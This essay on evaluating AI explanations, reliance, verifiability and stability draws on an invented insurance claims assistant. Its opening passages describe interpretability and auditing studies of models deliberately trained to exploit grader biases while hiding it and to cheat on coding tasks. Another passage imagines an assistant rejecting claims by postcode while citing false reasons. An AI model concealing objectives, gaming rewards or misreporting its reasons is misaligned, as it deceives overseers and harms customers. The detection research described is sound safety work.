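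Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the readable concepts to the small part of the brain's activity that a person can describe and deliberately reason with. The lens names only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express in a single unit, and it lists them without showing how they fit together. The researchers cannot make sense of some of these lists. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the readable part, as the Spanish continuation did. Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, though *J-Space*, an independent article, reproduces a small example on an open model.

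### Tests with a known answer

When there is no known right answer to check a method against, researchers can create one by training a model to have a particular hidden objective or habit. They then test whether the method can find it. Gurnee and colleagues ran this test on two models that other researchers had made.

One model, from a 2025 study by Marks and co-authors, had learned to cater to the supposed biases of the automatic graders used in training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing this. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even to a question like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older technique, which does not correct for differences between layers, found neither word even in the model with the objective.

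The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" near the top of the lens's lists. These words were common just as the model began its reply, but almost absent in an untampered version. They were already common when the model had been trained only on documents describing cheating and had not yet practised it. The lens may therefore have detected the subject matter of the training as well as an intention to cheat.

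Both tests were also easier because the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who did not would have to pick them out of long lists of harmless ones. Marks and co-authors had run a stricter test on their own model, in which four teams searched for its objective without being told what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only talk to the model did not. Even so, an objective implanted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary training.

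The insurer can also create cases where it already knows the real reason, without access to any weights. It could instruct a test copy of the assistant to reject every claim from one made-up postcode and give some other reason. If the copy follows the instruction, its stated reasons will be false by design, and the insurer can check whether its adjusters notice. The insurer can also run the change test on these claims to see whether the rejections stand when it edits the facts in the stated reasons but reverse when it changes the postcode.

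## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can be completely faithful and still be useless to its reader. Suppose an insurance claim is suspicious whenever the customer asks for more than the damaged goods were worth. A decision tree that compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold can only approximate this rule with many small steps, such as "the claim is above £400 and the goods were worth less than £390". Each step accurately describes how the tree decides, but an adjuster could read them all without noticing the simple comparison behind them. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, use a decision boundary of this kind to argue that a person can learn as little from such rules as from a neural network's weights.

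Tests of faithfulness can't reveal this fault, because they don't require anyone to use the explanation. To find out whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to measure what people can do with it.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation by how closely they resemble real use. At the most realistic level, people do their actual work with the explanation. The insurer's adjusters might decide live claims with and without the assistant's reasons while someone counts their errors. An important comparison is with explanations written by people, which show how much a good explanation could help. These experiments test the system on exactly the task it is meant for, but they take up skilled staff's time.

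Simplified tasks are cheaper, and laypeople can often do them. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from a case and an explanation, or say what would have to change in a case to produce a different output. The first task shows only which explanation people prefer, but the other two have right answers, so they test understanding.

The least demanding level of evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a property of the explanation, such as the number of rules in a decision tree, and use it as a proxy for how easily people would understand it. A proxy is only worth using after experiments with people have shown that it predicts understanding, and researchers often skip those experiments. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. One speaker there had counted nearly 250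 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications. Stumpf complained that many studies of explanations never involve humans.

### What to measure

Experiments with people usually measure at least one of the following.

| Measure | Definition | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | how often a person can predict the system's next output | show the case and the explanation, but hide the output |
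| Appropriate reliance | how often the person accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones | ask for a decision before and after showing the output |
| Joint performance | how well the person and the system do the task together | compare the pair with each of them alone |
| Reported trust | how much the person says they trust the system | use a questionnaire |

People over-rely on a system when they accept a wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. A person and a system have complementary performance if they do better together than either does alone. Stumpf and colleagues also recommend asking people how well they think they understand the system and comparing their answers with how well they can predict what it does, because people who overrate their understanding may use the system when they shouldn't.

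These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose two equally careful adjusters check the assistant's 500 decisions, of which 460 are right (these figures are also invented). One adjuster sees only the cited clause, while the other also reads a paragraph the assistant generated in support of its decision.

| | Clause only | Clause and argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 437 | 455 |
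| Right decisions rejected | 23 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 10 | 22 |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 30 | 18 |
| Reported trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The argument raises reported trust, but it also increases over-reliance, with the adjuster accepting 55% of the wrong decisions instead of 25%. The adjuster still judges more decisions correctly overall, 473 instead of 467, because right decisions are so much more common than wrong ones. A study that reported only trust and the adjuster's accuracy would make the argument look like a success, even though more than twice as many wrong decisions would reach customers.

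The argument does save time. The second adjuster rejects 23 decisions instead of 53. Deciding a claim from scratch takes 20 minutes, so she saves 600 minutes, minus the time she spends reading. The insurer would save at most 50 minutes for each additional error.

Even appropriate reliance can be a misleading measure of how well a person performs with an AI system. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical image-recognition system that is right 10% of the time and whose explanations always show whether it is right. Two people, Avery and Blake, rely on it almost perfectly, accepting its right answers and working out the rest themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, while Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches only 55%.

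Whether reliance counts as "appropriate" also depends on luck. If two identical loan applicants receive the same recommendation and only one repays, following the advice was appropriate in only one case. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever of the two, herself or the AI, she should have expected to do better, given what she knew. They consider joint performance the best objective because it measures the result people want.

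### Explanations that let people check the answer

Many experiments have found that explanations make people follow a system whether or not it is right. To account for this, Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves the decisions people make with a system only to the extent that it lets them verify the system's answer.

Their main example is deciding whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the system only answers "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws a path, she can check that the path crosses no walls. She then needs to solve only the mazes where the drawn path fails, so she and the system together can do better than either alone, even if the system is less accurate than she is. A faulty path does not prove that the maze has no valid one, so the check can only confirm a "yes".

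The same kind of explanation may let people check an answer in one task but not in another. If the question is where Einstein was born, a system can highlight the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, which is enough to confirm the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise for the special effects doesn't show that the review is positive overall, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

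Most experiments have used explanations of the second type, which show what influenced the system. These could still help by exposing an absurd reason, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. First, systems often make mistakes for credible reasons. Second, a system with a bad reason may still have the right answer, so a person who notices the bad reason has to work out the answer from scratch and saves no time. For some questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, the known facts don't determine the answer, which limits how much any explanation can help people verify it.

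Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people check the system's answer, and the person and system together did not outperform both the person alone and the system alone. In three more, the two together did outperform both, but they also did so when people saw only the system's answers and confidence scores. In the remaining five, the explanation let people check the answer, and the person and system together outperformed either alone. Those five tasks were mazes, quiz questions, questions about Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

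The theory fits all the evidence, but this is weaker support than it seems because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. The five successes also come from tasks with definite answers, so the type of task might explain part of the benefit. A better test would vary the explanation within one task. Fok and Weld suggest using a maze with three exits, where the task is to decide which exit is nearest. They predict that showing a path to the recommended exit would not produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would.

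The theory implies that an unfaithful explanation can still help with a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and then construct a careful argument for it, which others can check even though it isn't how the answer was found. Suppose the assistant rejects a claim because of the customer's postcode and then finds a clause that does exclude the damage. An adjuster who reads the clause can confirm that the rejection is right. But she wouldn't learn that the postcode was the reason for it, and the next customer from the same street might have no such exclusion in her policy. Fok and Weld limit their claim to isolated decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people understand a system's abilities over time.

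### Objections to the theory

When the system is much better than the person, explanations may improve results even if the person checks nothing. Fok and Weld acknowledge that persuasion helps here, because people who trust the system more will overrule it less. If the law requires a human decision-maker, matching the system's accuracy may be a reasonable aim, even though the person then contributes little. But the same persuasion does harm where the person is better than the system, and an insurer may not know in advance which claims those are.

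A different objection is that the theory is hard to refute. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, so whenever an explanation improves decisions, they could say it must have allowed some checking. Testing the theory therefore requires experiments in which people clearly can't verify the answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tried to create that situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations.

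| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full stated reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper calls stated reasoning and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", and concludes that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures support a milder conclusion. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw it judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as those who saw both sides. Two-sided arguments reduced over-reliance the most, but only by about seven points. With roughly 100 judgements of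 wrong answers in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is therefore a weak objection to Fok and Weld. It suggests that people who can't solve a problem may still get some help from explanations, but even the best groups scored only ten points above guessing. It also did not measure joint performance, because someone who correctly rejects an answer to a physics problem may still be unable to solve the problem.

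In the same study, people said after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the full reasoning. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. An insurer that chose between explanations by asking adjusters which were helpful could easily choose the wrong one.

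### Sources compared with explanations

If checking answers helps people, a link to a source should be more useful than a fluent argument. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

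Sources may help in ways other than letting people check claims. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe an earlier experiment in which sources reduced over-reliance even though people opened them only 22–28% of the time. They suggest that the reputation of the linked sites may have mattered more than what the pages contained. If so, a system that cited reputable sites for false claims might gain the same trust.

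*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) summarizes an experiment in which a language model judged whether claims from fact-checking websites were true, and 208 people decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. They could click to read two passages of evidence beside each verdict, but could not see where the passages came from. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. People named the evidence as the most useful source of information, whether the model was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. The experiment found no significant difference in usefulness between the two types of explanation.

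This is good evidence that people will consult sources when doing so takes little effort, but weaker evidence that they check them well, since people can open a passage without understanding it. Participants also knew their task was to assess the system, and an adjuster with a queue of claims may be less patient. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations, while those who trusted it less turned to the evidence. If adjusters behave the same way, those most likely to accept a wrong decision will be the least likely to read the clause.

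Other ways of making people more careful have drawbacks. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews experiments in which marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced over-reliance, but often took more time and did not reliably help people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of answers in which one was objectively better, with explanations such as supporting passages and notes on what each answer left out. Even with these explanations, people did not always trust the better answer more.

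### Reported trust across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and users' trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). Results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular system. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and few concerned generative AI.

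This correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, or whether the trust was warranted. A good explanation should raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one, so useful explanations might produce no correlation at all if researchers tested equal numbers of both. The invented argument that more than doubled the number of wrong decisions accepted would contribute to a positive correlation. The small effect is therefore not evidence for or against the usefulness of explanations, although it does undermine the common assumption that explaining a system will make people trust it.

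### What different audiences need

An explanation that helps an adjuster check a decision may be useless to an engineer who wants to repair the assistant. Sheh and Monteath propose describing such needs along three dimensions. Source is whether the explanation comes from the process that made the decision or from a later attempt to rationalize it. Depth is how far back the explanation goes. It may list the features that mattered, show how the model used them, or trace the model's behaviour to its training. Scope is whether the explanation justifies particular decisions or teaches people how the system behaves in general.

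They argue that investigators and regulators need explanations based on the system's real process, including how training shaped the model. They think a plausible account may be better than a true one for a user who is only surprised by a service robot, if she is more likely to understand and accept it. That may be harmless when a robot takes a longer route round a building, but not when a customer has to decide whether to appeal against a rejected claim. They were writing in 2018, before language models could produce plausible accounts of almost anything.

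Stumpf and colleagues go further and match some uses of explanations to measures of success. The table applies their approach to the claims assistant and adds a test for customers.

| Audience | Question | Suitable test of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the assistant misread claims about water damage? | whether engineers improve it more with the explanation than without |
| Auditor | Does it use customers' postcodes? | whether the auditor can predict its decisions, and whether the explanation is faithful over many cases |
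| Adjuster | Is this decision right? | how many wrong decisions she accepts, and how well the pair performs |
| Customer | Why was my claim rejected, and what can I do? | whether she can name a change that would have altered the decision |

For auditors, Stumpf and colleagues give priority to understanding, faithfulness, stability and coverage of many cases, and consider joint performance and reliance irrelevant. They also list the auditor's own trust in the system. This is a strange criterion, since a good explanation of an unfair system should reduce that trust. For users, they sketch an experiment in which a nurse chooses one of ten patients for a free intensive-care bed, sees the ranking of a system that is right 80% of the time, and then chooses again. The experiment mainly measures whether she picks the right patient and whether she follows good advice and resists bad advice. Testing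 whether she can predict the system's behavior is optional.

People who use a system for the same task can also want to know different things. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) give the example of a program that estimates house prices. A seller may want to know how to raise the price of her house, while an estate agent may want to know why the estimate differs from his own. Jin and colleagues tried 12 forms of explanation with 32 laypeople on four tasks and concluded that designers should let the intended users help choose which forms to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that the time available matters too. An adjuster with four minutes for each claim needs a much shorter explanation than an auditor with a week.

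The customer depends most on the explanation being faithful, because she usually can't run the assistant again or compare her claim with other people's. The insurer can test whether its rejection letters help. It could show some customers the letter and others only the decision, ask both groups what changes would have got the claim paid, and run the claims again with those changes. If the customers who read the letter did no better than the others, the letter did not explain the decision to them, however clear they found it.

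## Whether each requirement can hold without the others

The insurer could skip some of its tests if one requirement implied another. It would not need the rewording tests if good performance guaranteed stability, or the change test if people could explain every system they can check. Requirement A implies requirement B only if every possible system that meets A also meets B, so a single possible case of A without B, even a contrived one, shows that A does not imply B.

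With four requirements, there are twelve ways for a system to meet one and lack another. Each requirement is a matter of degree, so "meet" here means to satisfy it comfortably and "lack" means to fall far short of it.

| Meets | Lacks | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Stability | KataGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level but loses to opponents who know one trick |
| Performance | Verifiability | an accurate claims assistant that cites no clause, at an insurer that keeps no records and admits no testers |
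| Performance | Explainability | a network that detects skin cancer accurately, though no doctor can say how |
| Stability | Performance | a program that rejects every claim |
| Stability | Verifiability | a stable network that no efficient test can tell from one with a hidden backdoor |
| Stability | Explainability | an image classifier with a proof that no small change alters its answer, but no account of why it gives that answer |
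| Verifiability | Performance | an AI prover that succeeds in one run out of ten, but whose proofs a proof assistant can check |
| Verifiability | Stability | the same prover, which usually fails to prove again what it has just proved |
| Verifiability | Explainability | a computer-checked proof too long for anyone to read |
| Explainability | Performance | a one-line rule that rejects every claim for more than £1,000 |
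| Explainability | Stability | a single decision tree, which can change greatly when its data change slightly |
| Explainability | Verifiability | a simple published formula for the number of flood claims in 2050 |

Some rows are uncontroversial. For example, a program that rejects every claim is stable, because it treats a reworded claim the same way as the original, but it is wrong about every valid claim. Other rows are open to objections.

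### The difficult pairs

A system that is always right on a set of cases is also stable on them. Imperfect performance still limits how much the results can vary. If a system makes yes-or-no decisions and is right in a fraction p of its runs, two runs of the same case disagree, on average, at most 2p(1 − p) of the time. That is 14.7% for the assistant's 92%, about 2% for a system that is right 99% of the time, and 0.2% at 99.9%. But this limit applies only to cases that count towards the average. The ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudges rarely arise unless an opponent builds them on purpose, so KataGo can lose nearly all such games and still keep a superhuman record in ordinary play.

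A system can perform well without being verifiable, although nobody would then know that it performs well. If the insurer removed the citations from the assistant that decides 92% of claims correctly, deleted its logs and turned the auditors away, the assistant would still decide the same claims correctly. The insurer's customers, however, would have lost their grounds for relying on it.

The weak prover is less stable than its agreement rate suggests. If each run independently has a 10% chance of success, two runs on the same problem have the same outcome 82% of the time, mostly because both fail. But a mathematician would care that after a success, the next run still has only a 10% chance. A checker makes this tolerable, because 29 runs give a 95% chance of at least one proof that passes, and the mathematician can discard the rest. The prover performs well when combined with a checker and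 29 attempts, but that combination is a different system from the prover alone.

The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples contains every step, but it does not fully explain its result. Explainability requires accurate reasons that an audience can use, and no audience can use this proof. Similarly, a solver can prove that an ACAS Xu network never gives a certain piece of bad advice, even if no one learns what the network responds to in its input.

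Verifiability applies to individual statements, so a system's arithmetic can be verifiable when its forecast is not. Suppose the formula for 2050 takes this year's 1,000 flood claims (an invented figure) and adds 2% a year. Anyone can confirm that this gives about 1,608 claims in 2050, but nobody can yet check whether 2050 will bring that many, however well they understand the formula. The formula is therefore an example of explainability without verifiability only for its forecast.

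### Decision trees that change with their data

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The statistician Leo Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. The methods that grow them do much worse on stability. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) gives an example from the treatment of sarcoma, a type of cancer. A standard method grew a tree with four levels that used five features when it was given half of the patients' records, but a tree with two levels and two features when it was given all of them. A doctor used to the first tree would have to learn a new set of reasons.

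Breiman called the cause the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes it as many models fitting the data indistinguishably well but processing it in substantially different ways. When dozens of trees fit almost equally well, adding a few cases to the data can change which one fits best.

However, a theorem in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) implies that the new best tree can't be much worse than the old one. Suppose we score each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for its size, and the best tree for 10,000 cases scores 0.10. We then remove 100 cases and find the best tree for the rest. Removing 1% of the cases can lower or raise any tree's error rate by at most one percentage point, so the new tree scores at most 0.12 on the full data. *Boosted decision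 trees* (2022), a paper on decision trees in physics, likewise notes that small changes in a large sample can produce very different trees that perform equally well. With small samples, performance can vary a lot too.

This makes the tree a slightly imperfect example of explainability without stability. Once trained, a tree always gives the same answer to the same case, but retraining changes the explanation and perhaps some of the decisions. A clearer example would be a program that settled doubtful claims by tossing a coin and told its customers so. Its explanation would be true and easy to understand, but about half of its decisions on those claims would change on a rerun.

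*Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) contradicts the table by claiming that stability under retraining is necessary for accuracy in tree models, provided that a tree suits the data at all. Stability is not sufficient, since a tree with only one split may use the same split every time and still be inaccurate. The claim that stability is necessary is a good rule of thumb, because a method that picks up chance patterns in its data will both change with them and predict badly. As a strict rule, it fails whenever two features carry nearly the same information, because a method that switches between them will grow different trees that are equally accurate.

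### Twelve pairs and sixteen combinations

Four systems could supply all twelve pairs in the table if each met a different requirement and failed the other three. A full table therefore doesn't show whether any system can meet two requirements at once.

A system either meets or lacks each of the four requirements, so there are sixteen combinations. Examples that compare only two requirements at a time can't rule out that, say, performance, stability and explainability together guarantee verifiability. A counterexample would be an insurer that applies accurate, consistent rules and truthfully tells each customer which rule decided her claim, but lets no outsider see the rules, the records or anyone else's claim. Each of the other combinations needs its own example. Some may be impossible at the extremes, since no system can be both perfectly accurate and inconsistent on the same cases.

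### Reducing the list to explainability

*Redefining the NIST Definition of AI “Trustworthiness”*, a 2020 essay from Stanford Law School, argues that explainability is the only property the definition needs. It starts with seven properties that it attributes to NIST: accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. According to the essay, well-designed explainable AI delivers "Perfect information", which is relevant, easily understood and not prone to misrepresentation. Such information captures accuracy, resiliency and reliability, and mostly achieves objectivity. Safety and security overlap, and information that is easy to understand and hard to misrepresent already contains features of both. The essay also warns that adding any other metric could be harmful, because it could make assessments less accurate.

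The insurer could decide whether to rely on its assistant from an explanation alone if that explanation covered everything relevant, including how often the assistant goes wrong, on which claims, and how much its answers vary.

But a system can come with information about a property without having that property. A perfect explanation of the program that rejects every claim would show how bad the program is without improving it. Someone would also have to run the tests that supply the error rates, and requiring that the information not be prone to misrepresentation amounts to requiring verifiability. The Stanford Law School essay includes the other requirements in its definition of explainability, but the insurer would still have to measure each one separately. Reporting only a total score would be the greater risk, because a clear explanation could then offset a poor success rate.

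### Putting explainability inside verifiability

One recent framework treats explainability as part of verifiability but keeps performance and stability separate. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties that matter when people rely on AI agents to write and repair software: whether the output does its job, whether it fits the project around it, verifiability, stability, and how serious and how reversible failures are. The paper defines verifiability as whether the agent's output, assumptions and changes "can be checked, tested, or explained".

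Grouping verifiability with explainability is natural for programmers. A developer who asks an agent why it changed a line of code usually wants to know whether the change is right. Fok and Weld's theory that explanations improve decisions only by letting people check answers also supports treating the two together. But because the definition joins them with "or", it would count both a proof that only a machine can check and the formula for 2050 that anyone can follow as verifiable. A developer who heard that an agent scored well on verifiability would not know which of these it offered. Han's Verifiability Gap also includes explainability, but as a component that has to be measured separately. People also want reasons for purposes other than checking. A customer may accept that her claim was invalid and still want to know what to do differently next time.

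Pranav V and colleagues also raise a more serious difficulty, which is that their properties "are not independent". They write that verification is less useful when a system is unstable, because checking one run reveals little if the next may go differently. In the insurer's invented example, suppose each of the 100 claims that the assistant did not always get right has a 60% chance of being decided correctly in any run. A first run would decide about 460 claims correctly, but a second would decide only about 436 of those correctly. An auditor who verified the first run's correct decisions and assumed that the second run would repeat them would be wrong about roughly 24 customers.

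Instability makes claims about a system's future behaviour harder to verify, but its individual outputs can still be checked. A proof that Lean has accepted remains a proof whatever the prover does next. Checking a single run is less useful for predicting an unstable system's behaviour, but an auditor can still establish quite precisely how erratic the system is by running it many times.

The framework itself gives a reason to treat stability as a separate requirement. If a developer reads an agent's patch before accepting it, the patch mainly needs to be correct and suit the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch without review, stability and the severity of failures matter more, because the agent will also make its next decision unsupervised. Pranav V and colleagues suggest running coding benchmarks several times under identical conditions to measure stability directly, which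 a single pass rate does not do.

### Treating stability as performance on more cases

A third way to shorten the list is to treat stability as performance measured more thoroughly. The insurer could measure performance on one large collection that includes every rerun, paraphrase and misspelling of its 500 claims. Any change from a right decision to a wrong one would lower the score, and a system that scored 100% would have to be stable.

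The argument holds for a score of 100% but is weaker for lower scores. The assistant that always fails on the same claims and the one that fails at random would both still score 92% on the enlarged collection.

A stricter score would count a claim as a success only if the system got every version of it right. The insurer's assistant scored 80% on this measure over five runs. The other 20% combines claims it answered inconsistently with any it always got wrong. A majority vote over several runs can help only with the inconsistent ones.

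The insurer needs the right answers to measure the assistant's performance, but it can measure stability just by comparing the assistant's answers with one another. It can therefore test stability on today's claims, before anyone knows how they should be decided. A program that rejects every claim would pass this test, so passing doesn't show that the answers are right.

### Whether reliance needs an explanation

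Explainability is independent of performance, but this does not settle whether users should insist on it. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. If there is similarly good evidence that an AI system works, refusing to use it until somebody can explain it may lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports that several writers have described a preference for interpretable medical systems over more accurate ones as a possible "lethal prejudice".

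Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the fullest philosophical defence of relying on unexplained systems. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable:

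1. Verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
2. Robustness analysis, which investigates whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it.
3. The history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
4. The judgement of experts.

None of these requires anyone to see why the program chose a particular dose. The first three are roughly evidence of performance and stability, and they persuade an outsider only if the outsider can check them. Reliabilism therefore does without explainability by relying more on performance, stability and verifiability.

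Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools can't solve the problem they are meant to solve. To make an opaque program understandable, engineers build a second program that describes how the first one works. But a doctor has no better reason to believe the second program than the first, unless somebody explains the second too. This is a strong argument against accepting such a tool's output without testing it, but a weaker one against tools that someone has tested, since the change test compares an explanation with the original program's behaviour and doesn't require a third program to explain the second.

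They are less clear about whether transparency (some insight into a system's inner workings) is needed. They say that reliabilism does not require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Only the first statement fits their argument, because the dose program's record would be good evidence even if nobody had looked inside the program. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say that the most prominent worry their critics shared was about reliabilism's merits as an alternative to transparency.

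A justified belief may not be enough to justify an action. If a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both want to keep the baby safe, and the program's reliability does not settle which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to weigh each recommendation and discuss it with the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that they find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". They start with the difference between justifying a belief and justifying an action.

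### Models that people can read from the start

The argument about a second program that needs its own explanation does not apply to a model that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models. She calls the supposed conflict between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age or income, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

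Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its workings are a trade secret. CORELS, a method that searches for the rule list with the best balance of accuracy and brevity, found three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

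A short model also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see what the three rules leave out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this and so can't allow for it. Explanations made afterwards may add to the confusion, because a formula can imitate a program's results using different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may not have depended on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal record.

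Interpretability can improve performance. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models, noticing what was wrong with the data, and correcting it improved performance much more. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

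Bertsimas and Digalakis provide some support for her view of accuracy. In two of their six medical case studies, the most accurate single tree outperformed a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. But the comparison may be biased toward the single tree, because their method lets designers choose it using the same cases on which they later measure its accuracy.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Their dispute is over how often a black box is clearly better than a readable model. When the two are equally accurate, reliabilism gives no reason to prefer the black box. When the black box is clearly better, Rudin's first proposal would not forbid it, although she says she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needs one. Her evidence comes mainly from tables of figures, but an insurance claim is written in prose, which a list of three rules cannot process.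 The insurer could use a language model to extract the facts, such as the date of the leak and whether anyone was living in the house, and then apply a published list of rules to decide the claim. The adjuster could read the rules and compare the extracted facts with the customer's letter.

Other writers defend positions in between. Hatherley and colleagues point out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which matters to designers because a system can't help patients if doctors won't use it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that explanations made afterwards only approximate a black box, but argues that they can still make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The experiments Fok and Weld collected give that claim limited support. Blackman, who reviewed both sides of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against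 black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

That last distinction seems right, and it also applies to insurance. Proven reliability can be enough for an adjuster deciding whether to accept a result, as long as new claims resemble the tested ones and she can still overrule the assistant. It is not enough for someone who has to combine the result with facts the system never received, as a judge does, or for a customer deciding whether to appeal.

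### When explaining is not worth the time

Even people who want an explanation may have to do without one. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search. The explainer knows N concepts, including the one to be explained, and the listener knows K of the others. The explainer has to find a concept the listener already knows and connect the new one to it, but can't tell in advance which concepts those are. For example, an engineer explaining a diagnostic program that combines many decision trees might start with the mathematics and fail, when comparing the program to seeking several medical opinions would have worked at once.

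If the explainer tries one concept at a time, the expected number of attempts is

N / (K + 1)

If the listener knows ten of 300 concepts, finding a shared one takes about 27 attempts on average. Each attempt takes time, and each failure is evidence that the two have little in common. Suppose they start out considering every amount of overlap equally likely. They would then give the first attempt a one in two chance of success, the second one in three if the first fails, the third one in four, and so on. If the effort of each attempt offsets a tenth of the benefit of a successful explanation, it makes sense to give up after nine failures. With ten shared concepts among the 299 candidates, the chance of nine failures in a row is about 73%, so most such pairs would rationally stop even though an explanation existed.

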